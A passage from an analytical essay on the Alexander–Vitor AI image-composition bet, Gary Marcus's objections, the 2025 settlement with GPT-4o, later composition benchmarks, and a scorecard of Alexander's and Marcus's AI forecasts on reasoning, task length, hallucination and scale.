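| Farmer with a red basketball | Pass | Fail: nobody saw a farmer, and most of the balls looked orange |

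The doubtful llama image didn't affect the result, because Imagen would have had only two passes even with the llama counted. Alexander also needed the farmer image, and nobody was willing to count that as a pass.

Surge AI also showed workers pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess what the pictures showed. In the guesses it published, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. One person saw the bell around the llama's neck and another saw it hanging from its snout. Workers mistook the raven's key for a cane or an umbrella in the robot's hand. People can leave out a detail they have seen, so this is a harsher test than asking whether a picture fits its prompt. But it avoids a problem with Alexander's own marking, because someone looking for a bell on a tail is more likely to find one.

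The raters saw only the four pictures per prompt that Alexander had published, out of the ten Google sent him, although he made sure to include the best and later said that the other six didn't change much. Surge AI also acknowledged that higher-resolution copies might show the lipstick better.

In a separate comparison, 20 workers rated pictures from Imagen and DALL-E 2 for accuracy without knowing which model had made which. They preferred Imagen on the raven and the llama, and slightly on the cat, but preferred DALL-E 2 on the fox and the farmer. Some found the cat prompt ambiguous. DALL-E 2 had tended to put the hat on the robot, and one worker said DALL-E 2 would be much better if the user wanted that. Raters also disagreed about the farmer pictures. One worker thought Imagen had put a robot with a red basketball inside a cathedral, but none of the ten earlier raters had seen a cathedral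 interior.

This comparison makes it hard to accept that Imagen had gone from failing every prompt to passing most of them. Several workers praised DALL-E 2's 3D rendering and pixel art, so style may have influenced them, but each prompt specified a style, and a picture has to match it to be "correct in every particular."

### Marcus's reply and Alexander's retraction

Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, compared Imagen to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its foot. The horse was watching its trainer, who tensed up when it reached the right number. Marcus thought Imagen might likewise succeed on a few prompts without understanding how their parts fitted together.

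He objected that five prompts were too few, that ten tries at each were too many, and that Alexander had done no statistics. A simple calculation supports him. By Alexander's own marks, Imagen did better than DALL-E 2 on three prompts and the same on the other two. If the models were equally good, Imagen would still win all three of the prompts where they differed one time in eight, the same odds as three heads in a row. DALL-E 2 had failed all five prompts, so the test also couldn't show whether Imagen was worse at anything. Alexander's June reruns of GPT-3 had the same weakness.

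Marcus added that Alexander had tried several models and celebrated the best. If each of the four models he tested drew a correct picture only 5% of the time, each would have a 32% chance of winning the bet, but the chance that at least one would win is 79%. The terms allowed Alexander to choose the model, so this didn't break them, but it makes a single win less informative about what the winning model can do.

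Marcus recommended Winoground, a test of compositionality designed by Tristan Thrush and colleagues. It gives a program two pictures and two captions made of exactly the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and the program has to match them up. Marcus said it had 1,600 items. People got about 90% right, while none of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested did much better than chance. A bag-of-words program, which ignores word order, can't tell the captions apart, so this is a much better control than anything in the bet. However, it tests matching rather than drawing, and a program could be better at one than the other.

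Thrush had offered to help Google test Imagen on Winoground and had heard nothing for almost four months. Marcus suspected that Google had tried the test privately and failed, but he had no evidence beyond its silence. He also accused Google of giving exclusive access to a friendly writer. Alexander denied this, saying he had begged for someone to run his prompts and that any fault was his own. He stood by his claim to have found "some evidence" of progress, but agreed that Marcus had made sensible points about how much anyone can learn from five examples.

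By then Alexander had withdrawn his claim of victory. Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen* entry preserves the notice from an open thread, in which he wrote that most of the people surveyed thought one or two pictures matched their prompts, rather than three. He apologised to Vitor and added the episode to his public list of mistakes. The bet went back to its original deadline of June 1, 2025, after which Gwern ruled in Alexander's favour based on pictures from a newer model.

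## The 2025 settlement of the bet and what image models can compose now

On July 8, Alexander (2025) claimed victory again in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, this time with Gwern's agreement. He also reviewed three years of attempts at the five prompts.

| Date | Model | Prompts it got right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | None | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Cat | Surge AI |
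| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Cat, farmer | Edwin Chen of Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Cat, llama, farmer | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | All five | Alexander, then Gwern |

Chen made the January 2024 check to settle a question in Alexander's yearly prediction contest. Prediction market users had given a 62% chance that he would find a winner, and some were furious when DALL-E 3 fell one prompt short. It put lipstick on the fox in one picture, but the astronaut wasn't exactly holding the fox. The llama still had no bell on its tail, and the raven still had no key.

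By Alexander's own scoring, Imagen 3 passed the test six months before the deadline. He tried to get Chen to confirm this but couldn't reach him, so he let the bet run until the deadline.

### Five pictures and a ruling

On June 1, 2025, a reader made the final pictures with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, GPT-4o got every prompt right on the first try, far better than Alexander needed, since the terms allowed ten tries per prompt. A model that draws the right scene half the time would have only a 3% chance of getting all five right on the first try. Alexander now thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence.

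Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. He hesitated only over the farmer's basketball, which he was willing to call red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Some readers were stricter. One scored the set 4 out of 5 because the dark lines in the stained-glass picture, which should be metal strips holding the glass together, often don't connect. Others thought that the basketball was the usual orange, or that the factory looked more like an old boiler room. If a judge had accepted all three complaints, Alexander would have had two successful prompts, one short of the three he needed, but he would also have had nine more tries at each of the other prompts.

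Vitor conceded. He thought the terms had been roughly right and the prompts a bit too easy, and said he had been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot". He pointed out that he would have won with a two-year deadline. The table supports this claim, though nobody checked the models in June 2024.

Vitor still considered compositionality one of the main weaknesses of current AI. He had recently asked Claude to add a small feature to a script. Claude explained its changes well, but the script it returned was half as long as the original and didn't run. The request had two parts, adding the feature and leaving everything else alone, and Claude failed at the second, easier part.

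### The harder prompt and Alexander's two conclusions

Alexander then tried a harder prompt. He asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball under its arm and reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet. A raven with a key in its mouth had to be on the fox's shoulder. GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right. In one picture the raven sat almost an arm's length from the fox's neck, too far away to plausibly be on its shoulder.

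Readers got mixed results with the same scene. One had ChatGPT rewrite the prompt in more detail and got a better picture. Another said that Flux, an image model from 2024, had drawn it perfectly on the first attempt. But a third had just tried a version of Flux on the five easier prompts from the bet, and it failed nearly all of them. One picture from one user isn't a reliable way to compare models.

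Alexander concluded, as he had argued about GPT-2 in 2019, that pattern matching becomes understanding by degrees. He wrote that once a system can match patterns as deep as those people can match, we call the result "real understanding". He added that people are still much better at a certain kind of mental agency, but he considers this a difference of degree.

The pictures are compatible with his view but don't establish it. Vitor said in 2022 that such prompts required an internal world model. He may have been wrong, or GPT-4o may have some kind of world model. Someone would have to look inside the network to find out, as researchers did with the Othello program.

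Alexander's other conclusion was about the remaining errors. He compared GPT-4o to a person who hears a long request once and tries to remember all of it while drawing. He noted that models often fail at about the same point as people in mental arithmetic, managing two-digit multiplication but not three-digit. He admitted that he couldn't prove the comparison and that it had an obvious weakness, since the model can access the prompt the whole time. He expected the errors to go away once a model could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue.

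A reader who had generated thousands of images similarly described each prompt as having a budget. A model could produce a woman with blank gold eyes if the user asked for nothing else. If the user also wanted her to be a dirty martial artist in a futuristic city, the eyes tended to come out normal, even though the additions were easy on their own.

Another reader pointed out that image models also failed on some short requests, which limited memory alone wouldn't explain. They had great trouble drawing a clock at any time other than about ten past ten, even though "a clock showing half past six" contains little to remember.

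### Marcus's reply

In the comments, Marcus complained that Alexander had gone after "a rando" and implied that he had answered Marcus too. Marcus said AI had only "kinda sorta" met his own, slightly harder image challenges.

Two weeks earlier, in *Image generation*, Marcus had tried some of them on Google's newer Imagen 4. It drew text far better than the original Imagen, but it got all four pictures wrong when he asked for a horse riding an astronaut, and it mixed up a stack of coloured blocks. ChatGPT did better on some of his old examples, but when he asked for a tree on top of a monkey, it kept drawing a tree growing out of the monkey, even after acknowledging the mistake.

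In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2. He objected to the opening of Alexander's post, which described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". In his view, Alexander had proved a modest claim about five prompts and then celebrated as if he had proved a much bolder one.

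To show the difference, Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

A long prompt can make a fairly good model look bad. A model that drew each character correctly 80% of the time would get all five right in only a third of its pictures. But GPT-4o got three of the five wrong in that first picture, which would be unlikely for a model that good. Most of its errors replaced an unusual detail with the ordinary version, such as a person with two arms. Marcus is right that this falls well short of mastery, although Alexander had included a failure of his own in the same post.

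Marcus also argued that because the prompts had been public for three years, companies could have trained on them, deliberately or not, and he criticised Alexander for ignoring this. But Alexander had discussed it in the comments. He doubted that the bet was important enough for anyone to train on its prompts, and said that models did about as well on new prompts of similar difficulty. One reader proposed a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and Alexander posted a picture that the reader found convincing.

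Marcus's own tests also suggest that GPT-4o can handle new prompts when they are about as difficult as those people have already discussed. He reported that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a prompt that had not been part of the bet. He concluded that the model succeeds on prompts people have already discussed and does less well on new ones. But the new prompts it failed were also much harder, so difficulty alone could explain the failures.

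Marcus offered Alexander another bet. He had found half a dozen clear failures by GPT-4o in less than an hour, and he predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

### Misreading a request and drawing it badly

One reader tried several of Marcus's examples on ChatGPT. It drew a horse riding a cowboy very well and got a stack of blocks right. It made many errors when asked to draw a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that showed 3:20.

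The reader suspected that ChatGPT understood the request for the watch but couldn't draw it. Nearly all advertisements for watches show them at 10:10, so the pictures used to train image models show that position far more than any other. To test understanding separately from drawing, the reader asked ChatGPT to write code for a diagram of a watch at 3:20. The hands came out in the wrong place, but not at 10:10, and ChatGPT's accompanying text showed that it was aiming for the right time. Claude, which couldn't generate pictures but could write such code, got the diagram more or less perfect.

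Another reader repeatedly asked for a clock showing 4:50. The hands stayed at ten past ten, but at one point the model changed the numbers on the clock face instead. It seems to have processed the request but been unable to carry it out by moving the hands.

In 2022, Marcus reported that Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, had got Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut by wording the prompt in just the right way. Imagen could draw the scene, so Marcus concluded that the problem was in the connection between language and images. With the clock, the drawing seems to be a bigger problem than that connection.

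The distinction helps explain what had improved by 2025, but it rests on a few informal trials. ChatGPT might also use somewhat different abilities to write code and to make a picture, so good code would not prove that the picture-making part had understood. Marcus could fairly reply that someone who wants a watch at 3:20 gets the wrong picture either way.

### How much of the improvement came from size?

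Alexander told Vitor in 2022 that "you really do just need scale." Image models grew larger and trained on more data over the next three years, but their designers also changed how the models work.

DALL-E 2 and the original Imagen were both diffusion models, which start with a picture of random dots and adjust it step by step until it fits the prompt. Imagen's text encoder came from a language model, while DALL-E 2's came from CLIP.

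Captions on the web are often short and leave out who is holding what. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI also used a program to write long, detailed descriptions of its training pictures. A model can learn more about how objects are arranged from a caption that mentions the key in the raven's mouth than from "my trip to the library."

ChatGPT used to write a prompt and pass it to a separate image program. With GPT-4o, OpenAI moved image generation into the language model. The company has published little about how this works, but many people believe that GPT-4o produces an image roughly as it produces text, as a series of tokens. If so, one network handles both the prompt and the image, and each new piece of the image can depend on every word of the prompt and everything generated so far.

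| Change | Is it scale? |
|---|---|
| An encoder from a large language model | Partly. The encoder learns from much more text, but it also has a different training goal. |
| Detailed captions | Mostly not. The data is better, not just larger. |
| Pictures made inside a language model | No, this is a new design, though it benefits from the size of the language model. |

Alexander had earlier guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of DALL-E 2's mistakes. The history fits that guess better than the claim that scale was enough. A better encoder alone doesn't seem to have been enough either. Flux also uses an encoder from a language model, yet one version positioned objects correctly only 22% of the time on a standard test.

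Researchers could measure the effect of size by training small and large versions of one design on the same captions, much as OpenAI did with text for the eight models in the GPT-3 paper. Comparing DALL-E 2 with GPT-4o can't isolate that effect, because too much else changed between them. Vitor lost because he expected too little progress in three years, but his loss doesn't show whether size caused that progress.

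### Composition tests since the bet

The standard test is GenEval. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes it as 553 short prompts in six groups. The hardest groups involve position, such as one object to the left of another, and attribute binding, which means putting each colour on the right object. The figures below are from *Nucleus-Image* (2026), a report by the developers of one of the two models, so that model's scores aren't independent.

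| Skill | Qwen-Image | Nucleus-Image |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 99% | 99% |
| Two objects | 92% | 95% |
| Counting | 89% | 78% |
| Colours | 88% | 92% |
| Position | 76% | 85% |
| Attribute binding | 77% | 71% |
| Overall | 87% | 87% |

GPT Image 1, OpenAI's name for the image generator in GPT-4o, scored 84% overall. Both models in the table did worst at binding or position, the skills closest to those in the bet. But older models had done far worse on position: Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 34% and Flux scored 22%.

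Some of the remaining errors come from the program that grades the pictures. *EPIC* (2026) describes GenEval as largely saturated and says its grading program has become unreliable on newer pictures. Of 41 pictures that the program had marked wrong on counting prompts, the language model GPT-5.5 judged 35 to be correct. Researchers have since made a harder version, GenEval 2, whose prompts combine more requirements.

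Image models still struggled with unusual role reversals in 2025. *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced a test made of common actions and their reversals. Models reliably drew a cat chasing a mouse, but when asked for a mouse chasing a cat, they tended to draw the cat chasing the mouse. Yet they could draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is about as rare. The researchers suggest that the training data contains so many cats chasing mice that models default to the usual version, whereas boys seldom chase mice.

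If that is right, publicity may have made Marcus's favourite prompt, a horse riding an astronaut, harder. OpenAI had made the picture of an astronaut riding a horse famous, so later models may have trained on many copies of it. A later OpenAI model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, has still managed the reversal. The programmer Simon Willison shared a picture it made of a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle. The astronaut's toes look oddly flexible, but each figure is on top of the right thing. One picture doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

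Negation is a clearer weakness. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) compares pairs of prompts, such as a desk with a lamp and a desk without one. Downloadable models scored below 0.038 on the researchers' measure of sensitivity to negation, and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored only about 0.09. Depending on the model, the unwanted thing appeared just as it did when requested on 8% to 19% of the pairs, and was only partly removed on another 9% to 25%. In most other cases the thing was too faint for the researchers to classify, so the low scores don't mean that models ignore "without" nine times out of ten.

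These failures resemble the one with the clock. The word "lamp" in a prompt makes a lamp more likely to appear in the image, and pictures of desks often include lamps anyway. Alexander's comparison with working memory doesn't explain this, since a request as short as "a desk without a lamp" is easy to remember.

In July 2025, Ernest Davis, who had often tested models with Marcus, reran some of their old image prompts. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025), he gave GPT-4o 17 prompts he had tried on ChatGPT the previous November. The model had three chances at each, and Davis told it what was wrong after each failure. It failed four of the 17, compared with 11 in November with the same help, and its wrong pictures were mostly much closer to what he had asked for.

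GPT-4o could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge. It still couldn't replace an aeroplane's wings with an eagle's, and drew both pairs instead. When Davis asked for a bicycle without wheels, the first picture had a front wheel, and the chain was wrong in every picture. The model also failed three times on a new prompt, for a bicycle with both pedals visible and properly aligned. Davis shares many of Marcus's doubts, which makes his verdict that the model was "very substantially improved" somewhat more credible.

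Davis's results also show the gap between occasional and consistent success. He marked the first picture correct on 10 of the 17 old prompts, or 59%. A model with that success rate on every prompt would almost always produce at least one correct picture in ten, which was all the bet required, but it would get all ten right only about once in 200 attempts. At 77%, Qwen-Image's score for attribute binding, a model would get all ten right about 7% of the time. A model has to be right on 99% of its pictures to get ten in a row right nine times out of ten.

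The newest models may be closer to that than these figures suggest. *GenOlympiad* (2026), which is meant to test the limits of the best image models, refers to GPT-Image-2 and GPT-Image-2.5, both newer than the OpenAI models in the GenEval and negation results.

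## How the forecasts of Alexander and Marcus have held up

The image bet had a deadline, a pass mark and a judge. Alexander and Marcus have made many other forecasts about AI, but few have all three. The most precise ones have deadlines at the end of 2027 or later.

Marcus has mostly forecast what AI systems won't do. In Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalled proposing a test in 2014 that required a program to watch a video and answer questions about it. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he offered Musk a bet on five tests for 2029, including this one. He set out his expectations for GPT-4 in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4* (2022). In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, announced a bet on ten tasks. His later claims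 appear in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* (2024), his predictions for 2025, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) and *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

Alexander gives probabilities more often than Marcus does. Slate Star Codex's *Five More Years* (2018) contains his forecasts for February 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* (2023) grades them and adds new ones, mostly for January 1, 2028.

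| Date and forecaster | Claim | What would settle it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, Marcus | A program should "watch any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video and answer questions" | He set no date or pass mark | Too vague to score |
| 2018, Alexander | "AI beats a top human player at Starcraft: 70%" | A match by February 2023 | Happened |
| 2018, Alexander | "nobody being willing to say the spectacular achievements signify anything broader" | One well-known person saying so | Wrong as worded |
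| 2020, Alexander | GPT-like models with 100 trillion parameters in about two years | Model sizes in 2022 | Wrong |
| Spring 2022, Marcus | AI will pass fewer than three of five tests in 2029 | Tests of a single system | Open |
| June 2022, both | General intelligence will arrive without another paradigm shift: Alexander 40%, Marcus 10% | Agreement on what both terms mean | Too vague to score |
| December 2022, Marcus | GPT-4 will make "a significant number of shake-your-head stupid errors" | Error counts, but he gave no number | Right in direction |
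| December 2022, Marcus | GPT-4's reasoning "will still be unreliable" | Tests of GPT-4 | Right |
| December 2022, Marcus | "Fluent hallucinations will still be common, and easily induced" | Tests of GPT-4 | Right |
| December 2022, Marcus | Nobody will be able to "reliably hook up" GPT-4's output to other programs | A standard for "reliably" | Too vague to score |
| December 2022, Marcus | GPT-4 "by itself" won't be a general intelligence | Tasks such as driving a car | Right |
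| December 2022, Marcus | Alignment "will continue to be a critical, unsolved problem" | Harmful or biased answers from GPT-4 | Right |
| December 2022, Marcus | AI will shift from scaling to combining language models with other techniques "Within a decade, maybe much less" | What companies build by 2032 | Open, partly under way |
| 2023, Alexander | "I expect scaling to continue to produce gains" | He named no measure or amount | Too vague to score |
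| 2023, Alexander | A product like "AI plus an internal scratchpad" will be useful enough to release: 50% | A released product | Happened |
| 2023, Alexander | "AI can play arbitrary computer games at human level": 25% | An existing AI given a random game | Open until 2028 |
| 2023, Alexander | Marcus can still find three ordinary questions that the best language models usually get ridiculously wrong: 30% | Repeated trials of each question | Open until 2028 |
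| 2024, Marcus | "we won’t see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025" | One mental task that people still did better | Right |
| December 2024, Marcus | AI will manage fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | A panel of judges | Open |
| Early 2025, Marcus | "No single system will solve more than 4" of those tasks in 2025 | The same kind of panel | Probably right, never judged |
| February 2025, Marcus | "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI" | A definition of "pure scaling" | Too vague to score |
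| May 2026, Marcus | Claude Mythos will score "under 20% and perhaps under 10%" on the Remote Labor Index, a test of online jobs | A published score | Open |

### What Marcus expected from GPT-4

Marcus wrote of GPT-4, "I guarantee that minds will be blown", and predicted that it would solve many individual items from older tests but make mistakes on longer and more complex problems. This prediction was quite accurate. GPT-4 correctly answered many of Marcus's old examples, but a later version, GPT-4o, still made mistakes on school maths problems that contained irrelevant details.

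OpenAI agreed with Marcus about hallucination, the fluent statement of falsehoods. In its GPT-4 technical report, the company acknowledged that the model still hallucinated and made reasoning errors, though it scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy.

These forecasts cover whether certain problems will remain, but not how common they will be, so they would be equally correct for a model that makes mistakes every minute and one that makes them every month. Marcus later published the same list for GPT-5, explaining that he had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and trimmed a few lines. At the start of 2025 he judged that the predictions had largely held for every model released in 2024, except for the prediction about the field's direction, which was still pending.

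Marcus's forecast about connecting GPT-4 to other software has held up worst. OpenAI added a feature for this in June 2023, and programmers now routinely use systems in which a language model runs other programs. He could reply that these systems need a lot of ordinary code to catch the model's errors.

### The tests for 2027 and 2029

Marcus reused four of the five tests from the Musk letter in his bet with Brundage. The two men left out the cooking test because they didn't want the result to depend on robots.

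| Task | Offer to Musk, 2029 | Bet with Brundage, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its characters and conflicts | Yes | Yes |
| Answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text | Yes | Yes |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Yes | Yes |
| Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Yes | Yes |
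| Cook competently in any kitchen | Yes | No |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without hallucinations | No | Yes |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | No | Yes |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No | Yes |
| Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize | No | Yes |
| Write screenplays that could win an Oscar | No | Yes |
| Make discoveries that could win a Nobel Prize | No | Yes |

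Brundage wins only if AI can do eight of the ten tasks. Three of them are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, so AI must do at least one of these even if it can do the other seven. A reader told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal.

The stakes also favor Marcus. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, while Marcus gives only $2,000 if he loses. As an ordinary bet, this makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Both men said the odds reflected Brundage's confidence, not a lack of confidence on Marcus's part.

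In January 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. But they also gave a 96% chance that AI would pass at least three of his five 2029 tests before 2030. Both forecasts could be right, because AI could pass the 2029 tests on films, novels and proofs without writing a great book or cooking.

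Musk never replied to the offer, but others matched Marcus's $100,000 stake and brought the total to $500,000 within a week. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to pass three tests. He called this a clarification. The requirement fits his purpose of testing for general intelligence, but it wasn't in the original terms.

The proof test may be the closest to being passed. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. However, OpenAI chose what to publish, and the model was writing up its own results rather than translating other people's papers. The Brundage bet requires a system to translate 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. A system that translated each paper correctly 95% of the time would get all 20 right only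 36% of the time.

### Passing a test without settling the argument

A machine can pass one of these tests without settling the dispute about understanding. Besides the video challenge, Marcus had helped promote the Winograd Schema Challenge, the test of ambiguous pronouns that OpenAI later gave GPT-2. In a 2016 competition, the best program got 58% right, short of the 90% pass mark. By 2019, several language models with extra training for the task had scored above 90%. Marcus, Davis and other researchers reviewed this history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) and concluded that it shows how hard it is to measure intelligence with a substitute task.

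In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that success on benchmarks doesn't imply general intelligence. The Winograd case supports him. But if no test result would count as evidence of general intelligence, nobody can disprove a forecast about it. The Brundage bet avoids this problem because both men agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

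The bet Marcus offered Musk about 2025 was much easier for Marcus to win. Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of that year. As *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* (2024) explains, Marcus needed to find only one kind of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI couldn't. In March 2026, three months after the deadline, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve completely. Marcus was clearly right, but this doesn't count against Alexander, who hadn't made Musk's forecast.

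### Alexander's grades for himself

Alexander gave his 2018 AI forecasts an A. Six of them were yes-or-no questions with a single probability. One way to score these is to average the squared differences between each probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Alexander scored 0.06, which is very good for six questions. Only one question, about the computer strategy game StarCraft, directly concerned how well AI would think. Three were about self-driving vehicles, which he correctly expected not to be widespread by 2023.

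Alexander was proudest of having raised the possibility that AI would generate images and stories on request. He had written that if AI could do this, everyone would agree it was totally different from real art. He deserves some credit for imagination, but he hadn't said how likely AI was to gain this ability.

Alexander's forecast that nobody would see any broader meaning in AI's achievements failed within a year, because he himself called GPT-2 a step toward general intelligence in February 2019. He meant "nobody" loosely, but the forecast is weak evidence of skill because it was so loose and he graded it himself.

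Alexander's 2020 post on GPT-3 is harder to score because he mostly summarised other people's views and said he couldn't decide between them. By 2023 he was less sure about scaling. He thought GPT-4 might run short of training text, and that after two more tenfold increases in spending, training a model would be "bet-the-company money" even for large companies. He still expected models to keep improving, and they did.

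In 2023, Alexander gave only even odds to a useful product with an internal scratchpad. OpenAI released one in 2024, the reasoning model o1, which uses its own written reasoning as a scratchpad. Much of the progress since then has come from models of this kind, so Alexander was right to expect progress but unsure about the method that produced much of it.

The 30% forecast about Marcus is the closest either man has come to a fair test of their dispute. It requires three reasonably normal questions on which the most advanced language models, more than half the time, make errors that a human teenager wouldn't. Marcus's examples from 2020 didn't include a failure rate, which this forecast requires. Its remaining weakness is that someone has to decide which questions are "semi-normal" and which errors are "ridiculous".

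### Reasoning since GPT-4

AI reasoning has improved far more since GPT-4 than Marcus's forecasts for that model would suggest. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6%. Epoch replaced faulty problems between the two results, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the replacements alone can't explain such a large rise.

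ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to Alexander's forecast about computer games, because a model has to work out the rules of each game by playing it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% under its standard conditions. Six months earlier, the best score was 0.5%. The games are small puzzles made for a test, but Alexander's forecast was about any computer game. ARC Prize also says it isn't claiming that Astra is a general intelligence.

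Research from mid-2025 gave Marcus more support. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on increasingly hard puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy collapsed as more were added. The models also began to reason for less time as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

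In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus took this as evidence that even the newest models couldn't reason reliably beyond the kinds of problems they had trained on.

The best-known rebuttal, Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), made two main objections. First, some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one. Second, the Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, so 15 discs need 32,767 moves, more than a model had room to write out. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could write it.

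The objection about the rivers is correct. The one about length is only partly right, because accuracy had already collapsed by about 10 discs, which need 1,023 moves and should have fitted. But even a model that got 99.9% of moves right would finish only 36% of its attempts at 10 discs, so the collapse doesn't show that the models lacked a method for solving the puzzle. They were still less reliable than an ordinary computer program at carrying out a simple procedure, which is a large part of what Marcus had been saying.

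### Long tasks and the 50% standard

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

Some people on social media responded with alarm, and Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to calm them. He pointed out that the tasks were all software development and that 50% is a low standard. He also wrote that the key problem with these systems was reliability, which the graph didn't address.

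A simple model shows how much the standard matters. In it, a program has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, and a 50% chance of working for 16 hours without one.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours |
| 95% | 71 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes |

METR also publishes a version of its graph for an 80% success rate. Marcus described it as much lower but the same general shape, which weakens his argument. If time horizons double at the same pace for every success rate, requiring 99% instead of 50% delays a given result by only about six doublings. Marcus is right that nobody had shown that this pattern holds at 95% or 99%.

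Marcus called extending such curves the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after a baby whose weight doubles in four months and is projected to keep doubling at that rate until college. Growth like this does have to stop, and he listed possible reasons, such as shortages of energy and chips, but the analogy can't be used to predict when. He also cited a graph on which Mythos was close to the existing trend in a broader index of abilities. That is a good argument against a sudden leap, but the trend was rising, so it isn't evidence that progress had hit a wall.

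METR's researchers are cautious about the numbers too. They explained in a January note (METR, 2026) that a time horizon isn't how long an AI can work by itself, since models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos is best treated as a rough minimum.

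### Hallucination

Marcus's forecast about hallucination has held up better than his forecast about reasoning, at least through 2025. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 hallucinated on 33% of test questions about people, compared with 16% for o1, an older model that was worse at mathematics.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes hallucinations to how researchers score tests. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model should always guess, even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses a point, the model should guess only when its chance of being right is above 50%. OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on short factual questions.

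| Response | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly but gave about a third as many false answers. This supports Marcus's claim that more data alone won't fix hallucination, since the improvement came mainly from guessing less often. It also suggests that a fix may not require the explicit world models he recommends. A 26% error rate is still high, although the questions were deliberately hard and these figures are for models from 2025.

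### How much was scale?

By 2025, the largest training run no longer guaranteed the best model. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, published that September, that GPT-5 had probably taken less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI finding it more worthwhile to spend on further training of a smaller model. It expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

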